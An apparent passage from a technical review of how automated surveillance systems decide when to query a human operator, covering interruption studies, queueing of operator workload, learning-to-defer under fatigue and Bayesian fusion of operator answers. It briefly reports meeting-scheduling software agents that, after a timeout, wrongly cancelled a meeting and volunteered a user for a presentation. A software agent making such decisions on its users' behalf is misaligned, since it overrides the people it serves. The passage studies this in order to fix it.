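McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, compared ways of timing interruptions in a task modelled on a naval job. On US Navy ships with the Aegis system, an identification supervisor keeps the information about many tracks accurate while answering requests from superiors. McFarlane replaced the tracks with a video game in which the player moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy and bounce each one three times, in three different places. Each four-and-a-half-minute trial included 59 jumpers.

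The interruptions were 80 small puzzles per trial, which asked the player to match shapes or colours. Each puzzle covered the game, which continued unseen. The 36 volunteers, most of them recruited from a university's engineering students, tried four methods:

- Immediate: each puzzle appeared as soon as it arose.
- Negotiated: a brief flash announced the puzzle, and the player chose when to open it and could return to the game at any time.
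- Mediated: the software held puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air, or until too many puzzles had piled up.
- Scheduled: the software presented all waiting puzzles every 25 seconds.

Players saved the most diplomats with the negotiated method and the fewest with the scheduled one. One player, whose scores McFarlane gives as an example, saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with both the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled method.

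| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Completing all the puzzles | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Answering puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

The scheduled method probably did badly because it presented about seven puzzles at a time, and players had to finish them all before seeing the game again. The mediated method did not save significantly more diplomats than the immediate one. The mediated method measured workload crudely, by counting only the diplomats on the screen, while a player could also see whether one was about to hit the ground.

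McFarlane recommends the negotiated method unless small differences in promptness are critical, in which case the immediate method is better. For track 45, the system could combine them by announcing the query quietly at first, then displaying it if nobody has opened it after 20 seconds. McFarlane did not test this combination. The puzzles also had no deadlines and were unrelated to the game, whereas a query may concern a track the operator is already watching.

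Of the 35 players who gave a valid first choice, 17 chose the negotiated method, and at least five chose each of the others. Players tended to save the most diplomats with the method they preferred, so a base could reasonably let operators choose their own.

The display can also help operators return to their work. In research involving the US Naval Research Laboratory, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues proposed that people resume a task more easily if a warning gives them a moment to prepare for the interruption. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a simulated drone mission in which an interactive timeline of recent events helped people recover faster and more accurately.

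### While the query is open, and after the deadline

While it waits for an answer, the system can turn a camera towards the object as well as tracking it. If new data settle the object's type, the system should withdraw the query before the operator spends time on it. The system can also send the query to someone else.

If the operator doesn't answer, the system should leave the type probabilities unchanged. The operator may be busy or may not have noticed the query, as happened to some participants in the HARPS experiment. If the system treated silence as "bird", it would become most confident when the operator was too overloaded to answer.

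If no answer comes by the deadline, the system can apply the more cautious label, "drone", or decide alone using its type probabilities. For track 45, as for track 43, staying silent has the lower expected loss. That calculation already includes the penalty for a missed drone, so an extra rule favouring caution would count the penalty twice. The cautious label makes more sense when the probabilities are doubtful, for instance because the object looks unfamiliar.

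The system should mark any default label as unconfirmed so that nobody later mistakes it for the operator's judgement. Designers may have less freedom if the label could contribute to a decision to use force, because a US directive on autonomous weapons has a rule about seeking additional operator input.

### Plans with several steps

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe what went wrong when software had no good plan for when a user didn't answer. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants to manage meetings. An assistant had to decide whether its user would arrive on time, and could ask the user or decide itself.

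In the first version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. This ended the waiting but forced the software to make decisions it was bad at. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation the user didn't want to give.

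Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of steps, each of which either gives someone control of the decision or buys more time. "Ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, ask again, then decide alone" is one example. If the software asks a user and takes the decision back at time T, the expected benefit is

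∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_software − W(T)],

where p(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, Q is the expected quality of each party's decision, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until time t. The software should take control back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's better judgement.

The table shows some of their calculated benefits, based on rough estimates of how quickly users replied.

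| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The last column is more informative, and shows that asking first is a large improvement when the user is likely to reply soon but gains nothing for a large meeting when the user is away.

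More steps don't always help. Adding a postponement raised the benefit from 41.9 to 42.05 for a user in the office, but lowered it from 31.4 to 28.0 for a user who was away. In randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When waiting did little harm, the best plan was usually to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them.

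Ten people used the assistants between June and December 2000. After the researchers introduced the new method, the assistants never repeated the earlier serious mistakes, although this was everyday use, not a controlled comparison. Users could also forbid their assistants to take particular actions, such as deciding alone just before a meeting. A commander could impose similar limits on a surveillance system.

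The same reasoning applies at the base. Suppose track 46 also has 60 seconds to go but a 20% chance of being a drone. The operator's attention and accuracy, and the harm done by an interruption, are the same as before. No radar pass is due.

| Plan for track 46 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Alert the guards without asking | 0.80 |
| Ask, and do nothing unless an answer comes | 0.56 |
| Ask, and alert the guards if no answer comes | 0.43 |
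| Ask, try a second operator after 25 seconds, then alert the guards if neither answers | 0.43 |

Leaving the decision irrevocably to the operator is risky because one query in ten gets no timely answer, and the guards are then not alerted. Having the system alert them automatically if no answer arrives by the deadline removes most of that risk. Asking a second operator makes an answer more likely, but the extra interruption cancels out almost all of the gain.

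A base can't postpone a drone's arrival as it could a meeting, but it could put the guards on standby while it waits for the operator's answer. Standby would take fewer resources than a full alert and let the guards respond faster if the operator confirmed a drone.

Asking someone else is more attractive when several people share the work. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) presents a design for many drones and a few people. For each decision, a piece of software moves around the team and either gets a person's input or makes the decision itself.

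### Planning communication and sensing together

Planning when to ask the operator separately from where to point the sensors can waste both questions and sensor time. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga et al., 2020) combines both choices in one plan. In its simulation, a robot patrolled a corridor with an alarm in the middle that could be red or green. At each step, the robot could move or look at the alarm, and it could also send a message about the alarm's colour to a simulated operator who couldn't see it.

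The robot kept two estimates, one of the alarm's colour and one of the operator's belief about it. It received a reward for declaring that both were correct and a penalty if either was wrong. The designers set these amounts so that the robot would declare this only above a chosen level of confidence. It also received rewards for patrolling and a small penalty for each message.

The simulated alarm was red about 89% of the time in the long run, so when the required confidence was only 60%, the robot could report "red" once and never look at the alarm. When the required confidence was 90%, the robot could not reach it for one of the colours. The researchers got sensible behaviour by requiring 80% for red and 70% for green. If the required confidence were too low, a surveillance system at the base could similarly report "bird" every time without checking.

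Renoux and colleagues also tested the effect of lost messages. Losing 1% of them made no significant difference. With 10% lost, results varied more but were still good on average. At 30%, the robot stopped reporting green because its confidence that the operator knew was too low. The researchers conclude that when the connection is this unreliable, the operator needs to confirm the robot's reports. For the same reason, a query display should acknowledge delivery, so the system can tell a lost query from an ignored one.

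This robot could only report to the operator, not take in answers. The test supports planning messages and sensing together, but it did not measure how well such a system would use an operator's judgement.

In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020), fifteen participants made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice in the same small kitchen. The robot could ask "Where are you going?", announce its own plans or tell the person where to work. Its planner evaluated movements and messages together every 0.3 seconds, on the assumption that people would answer 90% of its questions. The penalty for sending a message was 15 times as high immediately after the previous one as it was three seconds later.

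| Robot's method | Average team score | Average time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95 seconds | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312 | 99 seconds | 4.4 |
| Joint planning | −236 | 88 seconds | 5.4 |

Under the fixed rules, the robot asked whenever no destination for the person had a probability of at least 35%. The rules also determined when it made announcements and gave instructions. It scored slightly worse than the silent robot, although the gap is small compared with the variation between participants. Joint planning scored significantly better than both, even though it produced the most messages. The differences in time were not statistically significant. Because the robot could also give instructions, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better-timed questions.

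### Two decision loops at different speeds

A surveillance system may update its tracks every second, while the operator takes 15 seconds to answer one question. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a method for finding the failures that such mismatches can cause. They treat the person and the machine as two loops that each observe, interpret, decide and act, possibly at very different rates. An analyst draws both loops and marks every point where information passes between them, then lists the possible failures at each point and traces their causes and effects.

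Their worked example is an invented system that recommends landing orders to an air traffic controller. The system fails if the recommended order changes too often or if the controller can't understand it in time. The controller might then ignore the recommendations or follow them without understanding them. One remedy for frequent changes is hysteresis, which means reversing a decision only after a change larger than the system's ordinary fluctuations.

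Applying the method to queries reveals several faults that are easy to miss. If the value of an answer fluctuates around the level that justifies asking, a query could appear and vanish repeatedly. Hysteresis would fix this by withdrawing the query only when the value falls well below that level. The picture could also change while the operator is studying it, so the display should freeze the image and keep the live view beside it. The frozen image also guards against swapped tracks, provided the system applies the answer to the object in that image, even if its track number has since changed.

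Larwood and colleagues' method can identify such faults before anyone builds the system, but it can't estimate how often they will occur. To estimate that, engineers would have to test the system with operators working at their normal speed.

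## How many questions can one operator answer well?

The examples so far have mostly dealt with one query at a time. On a busy evening, several may be waiting at once, and each delays the others. An operator who has been answering for hours may also become less accurate. A good rule for asking therefore has to account for the queue and the operator's condition as well as the track.

### The operator as a queue

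The simplest model treats the operator as a server who answers queries one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose each answer takes 20 seconds on average, so an operator who never paused could answer 180 an hour. The model assumes that queries arrive at random, independently of one another, and that answer times vary widely around their average, following an exponential distribution. The average time from query to answer is then

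1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of queries the operator could answer in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 120 queries an hour, this comes to 1/60 of an hour, or 60 seconds. At 160, it is 1/20 of an hour, or 180 seconds. A third more questions triples the delay, because the operator needs spare time to clear a backlog, and the spare time has fallen from a third of the hour to a ninth.

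| Queries per hour | Utilisation | Average time to an answer | Answers within 60 seconds, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 30 seconds | 52 |
| 120 | 67% | 60 seconds | 76 |
| 150 | 83% | 120 seconds | 59 |
| 160 | 89% | 180 seconds | 45 |
| 170 | 94% | 360 seconds | 26 |

The last column matters for an object like track 45, which would reach the perimeter in 60 seconds. Raising the rate from 120 queries an hour to 160 would produce fewer useful answers, because the operator would spend much of the hour on expired queries. Withdrawing queries when they expire would prevent most of this waste.

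The figures depend on the assumptions. If every answer took exactly 20 seconds, the average time would be 40 seconds at 120 queries an hour and 100 seconds at 160. But real queries often come in bursts, for instance when a flock of gulls crosses the fence, and this makes the delays longer.

### How busy is too busy?

Designers often quote 70% as the utilisation above which an operator's performance suffers. The figure comes mainly from research on air traffic controllers and on people supervising simulated missiles. In the queue model, nothing changes sharply at 70%. The average time to an answer rises from 3.3 times the answering time at 70% utilisation to 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%. It therefore seems best to treat 70% as a warning that delays will soon grow quickly.

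The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a busy operator works as efficiently as an idle one. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 people supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles. At high utilisation, the operators were slower to switch their attention to the vehicles, so the vehicles waited longer. A computer model of the task made better predictions when it included this effect.

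These delays can greatly reduce how much one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Drones waited mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

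Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. In the paper's experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles without having to intervene. Coventry University recommends a limit of five vehicles. That limit doesn't apply to queries, because a vehicle needs continual attention while a query ends when the operator answers it.

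A base can instead budget the operator's time. If radio calls, the log and routine checks take up 40% of it, and the limit on utilisation is 70%, 30% is left for queries. At 20 seconds each, that allows 54 queries an hour.

### Quiet watches and rare targets

Too little work can also be a problem, since the decline in detection that Mackworth studied occurs during long watches with few events. But in long, quiet simulated missions with unmanned vehicles, operators tended to keep themselves busier than the mission required, and their performance did not necessarily suffer.

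People searching images also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Signal detection theory offers an explanation by separating how well a person can tell two things apart, d′, from how much evidence the person needs before reporting one of them. When nearly everything is a bird, an operator maximizes correct answers by requiring strong evidence before answering "drone". If a share p of the objects are drones, the best evidence threshold is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ higher than when drones and birds are equally common.

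The table applies this to an operator who would be right 90% of the time if drones and birds were equally common (d′ = 2.56).

| Share of queried objects that are drones | Drones the operator calls birds | Birds the operator calls drones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 23% | 3% |
| 5% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 70% | 0.1% |

Real operators may adjust less than this. If they adjusted fully and 5% of queried objects were drones, an answer about track 43 would be worth about 0.27 units instead of 0.355. The system would also misjudge the operator's answers if it used error rates from a test in which half the objects were drones.

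One remedy is to mix recordings of known drones into the live queries. Drones would then be less rare on the operator's screen, and the system could measure the operator's current accuracy. The operator would also get feedback, which reduced the vigilance decline in the research that Klein and Feltmate reviewed. Test queries take as long as real ones, so quiet hours are the best time for them.

### Advice on how long to look

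Software can also protect an operator's attention by managing the time spent on each picture. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013) designed software for an operator who judges whether drone pictures show anything unusual. They assume evidence builds up in the operator's mind at a steady rate, r, with random noise of size σ. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the chance of a correct answer after time t is Φ(r√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

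In their example, accuracy is 83% after 10 units of time, 91% after 20 and 97% after 40, so when a queue is forming, it is usually better to spend 20 units on each of two objects than 40 on one. *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (Kumar, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2023) assumes similar diminishing returns when planning how long a drone should film each location.

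Srivastava and colleagues' software weighs the expected accuracy against a penalty for keeping other pictures waiting. It recommends skipping a picture if the penalty exceeds the benefit of looking. It also recommends breaks, because in its model people react slowly when their recent utilisation, u, is very high or very low. When u passes a set limit, the software suggests a break of τ ln(u/u*), where u* is the ideal utilisation and τ reflects how quickly u responds to work and rest. If u were 90%, u* 60% and τ five minutes, the break would last about two minutes.

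In a simulation with four regions, the software allowed the maximum time for each picture once the simulated operator strongly suspected a problem, and the queue grew substantially. After confirming an anomaly, the software dropped waiting pictures until only one was left. That rule would be dangerous at a base, because a dropped picture could show a second drone.

*Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested software that advises people when to stop searching an image. Eighteen participants searched simulated aerial images for a person and judged whether that person had a weapon, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The software displayed "Explore" in red until the time spent, the number of eye movements and the areas covered all suggested that more searching would add little. It then displayed "Move On" in green.

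The average time per image fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds, which Deza and colleagues describe as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although they report an average saving of only 0.31 seconds in their statistical test. Participants completed only 7% more images in a 20-minute session (58, up from 54), presumably because rating scales and other steps took up most of the session. Accuracy did not change significantly, but a test with 18 people could easily miss a small decline. Half of the images contained a person, so the experiment does not show whether the advice is safe when targets are rare.

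Small savings in answer time can still be valuable when the operator is very busy. In the queue example, at 160 queries an hour, cutting the average answer from 20 seconds to 19 would reduce the delay from 180 seconds to 122.

### Inferring workload during a mine search

A system can also adjust its advice to the operator's workload, but it has to infer that workload from behaviour. In *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, Gupta and Srivastava (2023) recruited 100 people online and split them into five groups of 20. Each participant watched 48 short videos of a simulated seabed, which kept joining a queue, and pressed a key when they saw a mine. They also had to press another key when a green light turned red, and slow reactions suggested a high workload.

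The model, trained on the first group's results, had two hidden workload states, normal and high. After each video, the software used the participant's detections, false alarms and reaction time to update the probability of each state. It then chose between a slow version of the next video and one three times as fast. At high workload, people missed more mines in the fast videos, but their detection rate in the slow ones hardly changed. The software therefore chose the slow version when workload was probably high and the queue was short, and the fast one otherwise.

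Participants scored points for finding mines and lost points for false alarms and videos left waiting. In some groups, they or the software could delegate a video to an automatic detector for a fixed, fairly low number of points.

| Available choices | Average score when participants chose | Average score when software chose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or fast | 1,317 | 1,666 | 26.5% |
| Slow, fast or delegate | 911 | 1,370 | 50.3% |

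The 50.3% gain is larger only because the participants who could delegate scored so poorly. The software scored 18% lower with delegation than without it. Gupta and Srivastava suggest that the software sometimes delegated videos that people could have handled well despite a high workload. Participants who chose for themselves barely changed their speed as the queue grew, which supports giving them advice.

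Instead of the coloured light, a surveillance system could use the time an operator takes to open a query, and hold back less valuable queries when responses slow down. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a design for the US Air Force Research Laboratory that also uses physiological signs of workload to move tasks between an analyst and software. The developers tested the design's decision rules only in simulation.

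### Choosing how many to ask

These designs mostly manage work that has already reached the operator. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) addresses how much work to send. In the paper, software examines a batch of objects, classifies some and refers the rest to an operator, whose answer is final. The operator becomes less accurate as the number of referrals, w, increases.

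For each object, the software calculates the expected cost of deciding alone minus the expected cost of leaving the decision to an operator with w referrals. Kaza and colleagues proved that, for any given w, the best choice is to refer the w objects with the largest differences. The software repeats the calculation for every possible w and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

Suppose five tracks have a 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% chance of being a drone. A missed drone is a loss of 10 units and a false alert is a loss of 1, as before. The accuracy figures below are invented.

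| Number of queries | Operator's accuracy | Tracks queried, by chance of a drone | Total reduction in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 90% | 10%, 20% | 1.23 |
| 3 | 85% | 5%, 10%, 20% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 80% | 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 70% | All | −0.14 |

Three queries are best here. A fourth would help with its own track but make the other three answers less reliable, and asking about all five would be worse than asking nothing. With an added penalty of 0.1 units per interruption, two queries would be best. The ranking of queries also changes with the load. A query about the 30% track is worth more than one about the 3% track at 90% accuracy, but less at 80%.

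Kaza and colleagues, supported by Canada's Department of National Defence, tested the method with people who labelled objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. The participants had been given a rule to follow, but they made mistakes under time pressure. The first experiment measured how their accuracy fell with load. The second compared the method with a "blind" one that used the average abilities of the software and the operator but not the data on individual objects. The new method did significantly better. This supports choosing carefully which objects to refer, but it doesn't separately show the benefit of changing the number from batch to batch.

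### Operators who tire or change

Kaza and colleagues' operator starts every batch fresh. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system that also counts how many cases it has already sent to a person. Their simulated people become more accurate briefly as they warm up, then less accurate as cases accumulate. In one test with everyday photographs, accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%.

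Whether the system should ask depends partly on how many questions it has already asked, so it may refer an object to the operator early in a session but handle a similar one itself later. For Track 43, an answer is worth 0.355 units when the operator is right 90% of the time but only 0.065 at 70%. If an interruption does 0.1 units of harm, the system should stop asking about such tracks once accuracy falls below about 72%.

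Training also enforces a minimum and maximum share of cases that go to the person. On four image datasets, the method beat existing ones at every share Zhang and colleagues tested. However, the simulated people tired only when they received cases, and they never recovered during a session. An operator in this model would stay fresh through a long night without queries, which contradicts the research on vigilance.

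*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers along with the current case, without assuming any particular pattern of fatigue. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast X-rays, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A similar drop at the base would mean many more birds labelled as drones.

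In Mou and colleagues' main test, simulated people classified everyday photographs, with accuracy that rose and fell as it had for three real annotators. The new method raised the combined accuracy of person and software from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The method also did better on chest X-rays, but for that test the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make differences between methods easier to see.

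The recent record contributed surprisingly little. Without feedback on whether answers were right, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points on the photographs, because it had already learned how accuracy usually changed over a session. Feedback mattered more when a person departed from that pattern. A base that rarely finds out what an object was could therefore learn the usual pattern from recorded tracks and use occasional test queries to detect nights when an operator does worse than usual. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that stops asking a tired person cannot detect when that person recovers, and test queries would also solve this problem.

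When several operators are available, the system also has to share the work among them. Standard training tends to favour the most accurate person, who may then become overloaded. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) adds a training constraint that controls how cases are divided between the people and the software. To keep to those shares, the system may send a query to the second-best operator or decide alone. But a limit on the average share does not prevent bursts, so an operator who receives 10% of the cases over a month could still get 50 queries in half an hour.

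### When clutter fills the queue

Birds, bad weather and decoys can create many doubtful tracks at once. None of the studies above tested its method against an opponent deliberately wasting the operator's time, but the queue model shows what priorities and limits could achieve.

Suppose 160 queries arrive each hour and 20 of them are urgent. If the operator finishes the current query and then takes any urgent one first, urgent queries are answered in 40 seconds on average, compared with 180 seconds without priorities. The others take 200 seconds, only 20 seconds longer than without priorities. If clutter then raises the total to 240 an hour, which is more than the operator can handle, urgent queries still take only about 43 seconds, but the backlog of other queries keeps growing.

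Limiting the queue prevents the pile-up. If the system sending 240 queries an hour allowed only two to wait while the operator answered a third, the average time to an answer would be 44 seconds, even without priorities. The system would have to decide alone on the 37% of queries that didn't fit. It should drop the least valuable queries, which may not be the newest.

This also makes the downside of asking easier to estimate. When the queue is full, asking about one track means dropping a query about another, so the downside is at least the value of the dropped query. The threshold for asking should therefore rise as the queue fills.

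Priorities and limits work only if the system can identify the important queries. A convincing decoy has the same type probabilities as a drone, so it will get the same priority and take as much of the operator's time. Combining similar objects into one query would help with a flock of gulls, but a drone flying among them could be labeled a gull too. A second operator is more expensive but doesn't require the system to distinguish decoys from drones. At 160 queries an hour, two operators sharing a single queue would cut the average time to an answer from 180 seconds to 25.

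## How much accuracy do operators' answers add?

Operators can be wrong even when they have plenty of time to answer, so the system has to allow for errors when it updates the probabilities of each object's type. In the most complete simulation of such a system, a good operator's answers roughly halved the number of misidentified objects. Experiments with real people give more mixed results, partly because cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too.

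### Combining an answer with the sensor evidence

With only two types, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a single number. With more types, the system needs a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the operator gives each answer for each type of object. After each answer, the system multiplies each type's current probability by the chance that the operator would give that answer for an object of that type, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

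Suppose an operator answers "drone" for 90% of drones, 10% of birds and 40% of balloons.

| Type | Probability before | Chance of the answer "drone" | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 45% | 90% | 0.405 | 83% |
| Bird | 45% | 10% | 0.045 | 9% |
| Balloon | 10% | 40% | 0.040 | 8% |

The answer almost rules out a bird but hardly changes the chance of a balloon, because this operator often mistakes balloons for drones.

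*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) uses this method and also calibrates the classifier. Without calibration, an overconfident classifier can outweigh a better-informed person. Suppose the classifier gives a track a 95% chance of being a bird, but its judgements at that confidence are right only 80% of the time. An operator who is right 90% of the time says "drone". If the system uses the 95% figure, the chance of a drone rises only to 32%, and the system still labels the object a bird. With the corrected figure of 80%, the chance of a drone rises to 69%.

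### Learning how often the operator is wrong

The simplest way to find an operator's error rates is to test them on recorded tracks of known type, but a short test is unreliable. An operator who is right 70% of the time will identify at least nine out of ten tracks correctly in about one test in seven.

Muesing's design therefore starts with a cautious guess at an operator's accuracy, expressed as imaginary past answers, and revises it as real answers come in. In the simulation described below, Muesing began with the equivalent of 15.5 answers, 13 of them correct, or about 84%. If an operator then gave 20 answers and only 10 were right, the estimate would fall to 23 out of 35.5, or 65%. The more real answers the system collects, the less the imaginary ones matter. This record takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

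A base often won't find out whether an answer was right, but the system can still learn about the operator's accuracy from how often the operator agrees with the classifier. Suppose there are two types of object, the classifier is right about 80% of objects, and the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. An operator who is right 90% of the time will agree with the classifier on 74% of objects, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. An operator who is right 70% of the time will agree on only 62%. Under these assumptions, the system can calculate the operator's accuracy from the rate of agreement. *Combining Human Predictions* includes a more general method that learns the confusion matrix and the calibration without knowing any object's true type.

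This reasoning fails badly if the operator and the classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, and half of the classifier's mistakes are also the operator's. They will then agree on 80% of objects. If their mistakes were unrelated, only a perfect operator would agree with the classifier that often, so a system that assumes unrelated mistakes would estimate the operator's accuracy at 100% instead of 80%.

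### Counting the same judgement twice

An operator's answers about the same track usually aren't independent. Suppose track 41 has a 48% chance of being a drone. If an operator who is right 90% of the time says "drone", the chance rises to 89%. If the operator looks at the same picture again and repeats "drone", a system that treats the two answers as independent will raise the chance to 99%. That is too high, because anything in the picture that misled the operator the first time would probably do so again.

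In Muesing's model, the probability of each answer can depend on the previous answer as well as on the object's type. For example, an operator who has correctly called a drone a drone might repeat the answer 95% of the time, and one who has mistaken a bird for a drone might repeat the mistake 70% of the time. A second "drone" answer then multiplies the odds that the object is a drone by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, whereas an independent answer would multiply them by 9. The probability rises only from 89% to 92%.

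The model takes into account only the previous answer. This keeps the number of error rates manageable, but it could miss a mistake that an operator stops making and later repeats.

### A simulation of the whole process

Muesing combined querying, fusion and learning about the operator in one simulation, and *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Online Dynamic Target Characterization* (Muesing, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) is the journal version. Simulated sensors in space measured how the strength of each target's signal changed over 100 frames. Muesing left out the units and the targets' identities so that the data could be public. Each of the five target types had a typical signal curve with four stages, such as take-off. Random noise and simulated weather made the curves harder to distinguish.

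Muesing's classifier was a hidden Markov model trained on 500 labelled tracks. This kind of model represents a target as moving through stages the sensor can't measure directly, and calculates how likely each type of target is to produce the measured signal. Without operators' help, the classifier was right about 80% of the time. It did worst on two types that resembled the others, recognising 63% of one and 58% of the other.

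At every frame, the system either let the classifier continue or handed the track to the operator. To estimate how well the operator would do, it ran 100 simulated trials. In each, it picked a possible type and a possible set of operator error rates, generated answers that such an operator might give, fused them, and checked whether the result was right. A correct result earned 1 point and a mistake lost 1. The system compared the operator's score with the classifier's expected score, which was based on earlier tests, and handed over the track only if it estimated that the operator would do 45% better.

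After a handover, the software had to estimate the type and the operator's error rates together, because neither was known for certain. It used Gibbs sampling, which alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. The software first picked a type at random, with likelier types picked more often. It then treated that type as correct, marked each answer right or wrong, updated the operator's record and picked error rates that fitted the record. Those error rates gave new type probabilities for the next pick. The software repeated this cycle 5,000 times for each new answer and discarded the early cycles. It estimated each type's probability as the share of the remaining cycles in which that type was picked.

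The system accepted a type only when its probability reached 90%. It then carried the updated error rates forward to the next track, but did not revise its conclusions about earlier tracks.

Muesing ran the simulation 30 times with 100 tracks per run and gave the system four simulated operators of differing skill. The handover column gives the average frame at which the system asked for help, as a range from the earliest type to the latest. A value of 100 would mean it never asked.

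| Share of the operator's answers that were correct | Accuracy of the combination | Average frame at handover |
|---|---|---|
| 92.2% | 90% | 32 to 55 |
| 80.2% | 83% | 55 to 79 |
| 75.8% | 80% | 67 to 90 |
| 71.6% | Approaching 80% | 73 to 96 |

The best operator raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, with the largest improvements on the two types that the classifier identified least accurately. The second operator's gain of 3 points is small but probably not due to chance, given 3,000 tracks. With the weakest operator, the system got several of the first tracks wrong because its initial estimate of the operator's accuracy was too high. It soon learned to stop asking and relied on the classifier for nearly every track.

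The operators' answers included exclusions, and someone who knew nothing and ruled out one of five types at random would be right 80% of the time. The table therefore doesn't show that an operator has to be about as accurate as the classifier. Muesing suggests that an operator stops being useful at about 75% accuracy, but that figure depends on the mix of answers, the classifier's accuracy and the threshold for asking.

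With ten types, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69%, and the best operator raised it to 85%. Muesing had to raise the threshold for asking because the system would otherwise have asked about tracks almost as soon as they appeared. For a few types, accuracy was slightly lower with the operator's help. Their signals probably became distinctive only late in the track, and the classifier stopped processing new frames once it handed a track over. A system at the base should keep processing sensor data while the operator is looking.

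### What happened when the system counted answers as independent

Muesing also ran a version that treated every answer as independent. It received the same tracks and answers and handed tracks over at the same frames. With five types and the best operator, it did worse than the classifier alone, purely because of how the software used the answers. It recognised more of the two difficult types but made more mistakes on the other three, and its judgements were least reliable when its confidence was highest.

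With ten types, the same version did improve on the classifier, because the classifier was wrong so often that even badly weighted answers helped. The improvement was smaller than with the version that allowed for repetition.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards Muesing's approach. The simulated operators tended to repeat themselves, and the software generated their answers from the same model that the better version used to interpret them. Real operators' answers might depend less on their earlier ones, or depend on them in ways the model doesn't capture.

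Allowing for repetition can require a lot of data. With five types there are ten possible answers, so recording how often each answer follows every possible previous answer, for each type, takes 500 numbers. With ten types it takes 4,000. Muesing tried a simpler version that sorts answers into four kinds: correctly naming a type, wrongly naming one, correctly excluding one and wrongly excluding one. This version needs only 16 numbers, however many types there are. It was as accurate as the full version and took about 3 minutes of computing for 100 tracks, while the full version took 15.

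The system had trouble learning even 16 numbers when some mistakes were rare. The best operator hardly ever excluded the correct type, so the system learned little about what that operator would say after making that mistake.

### How far to trust the simulated gain

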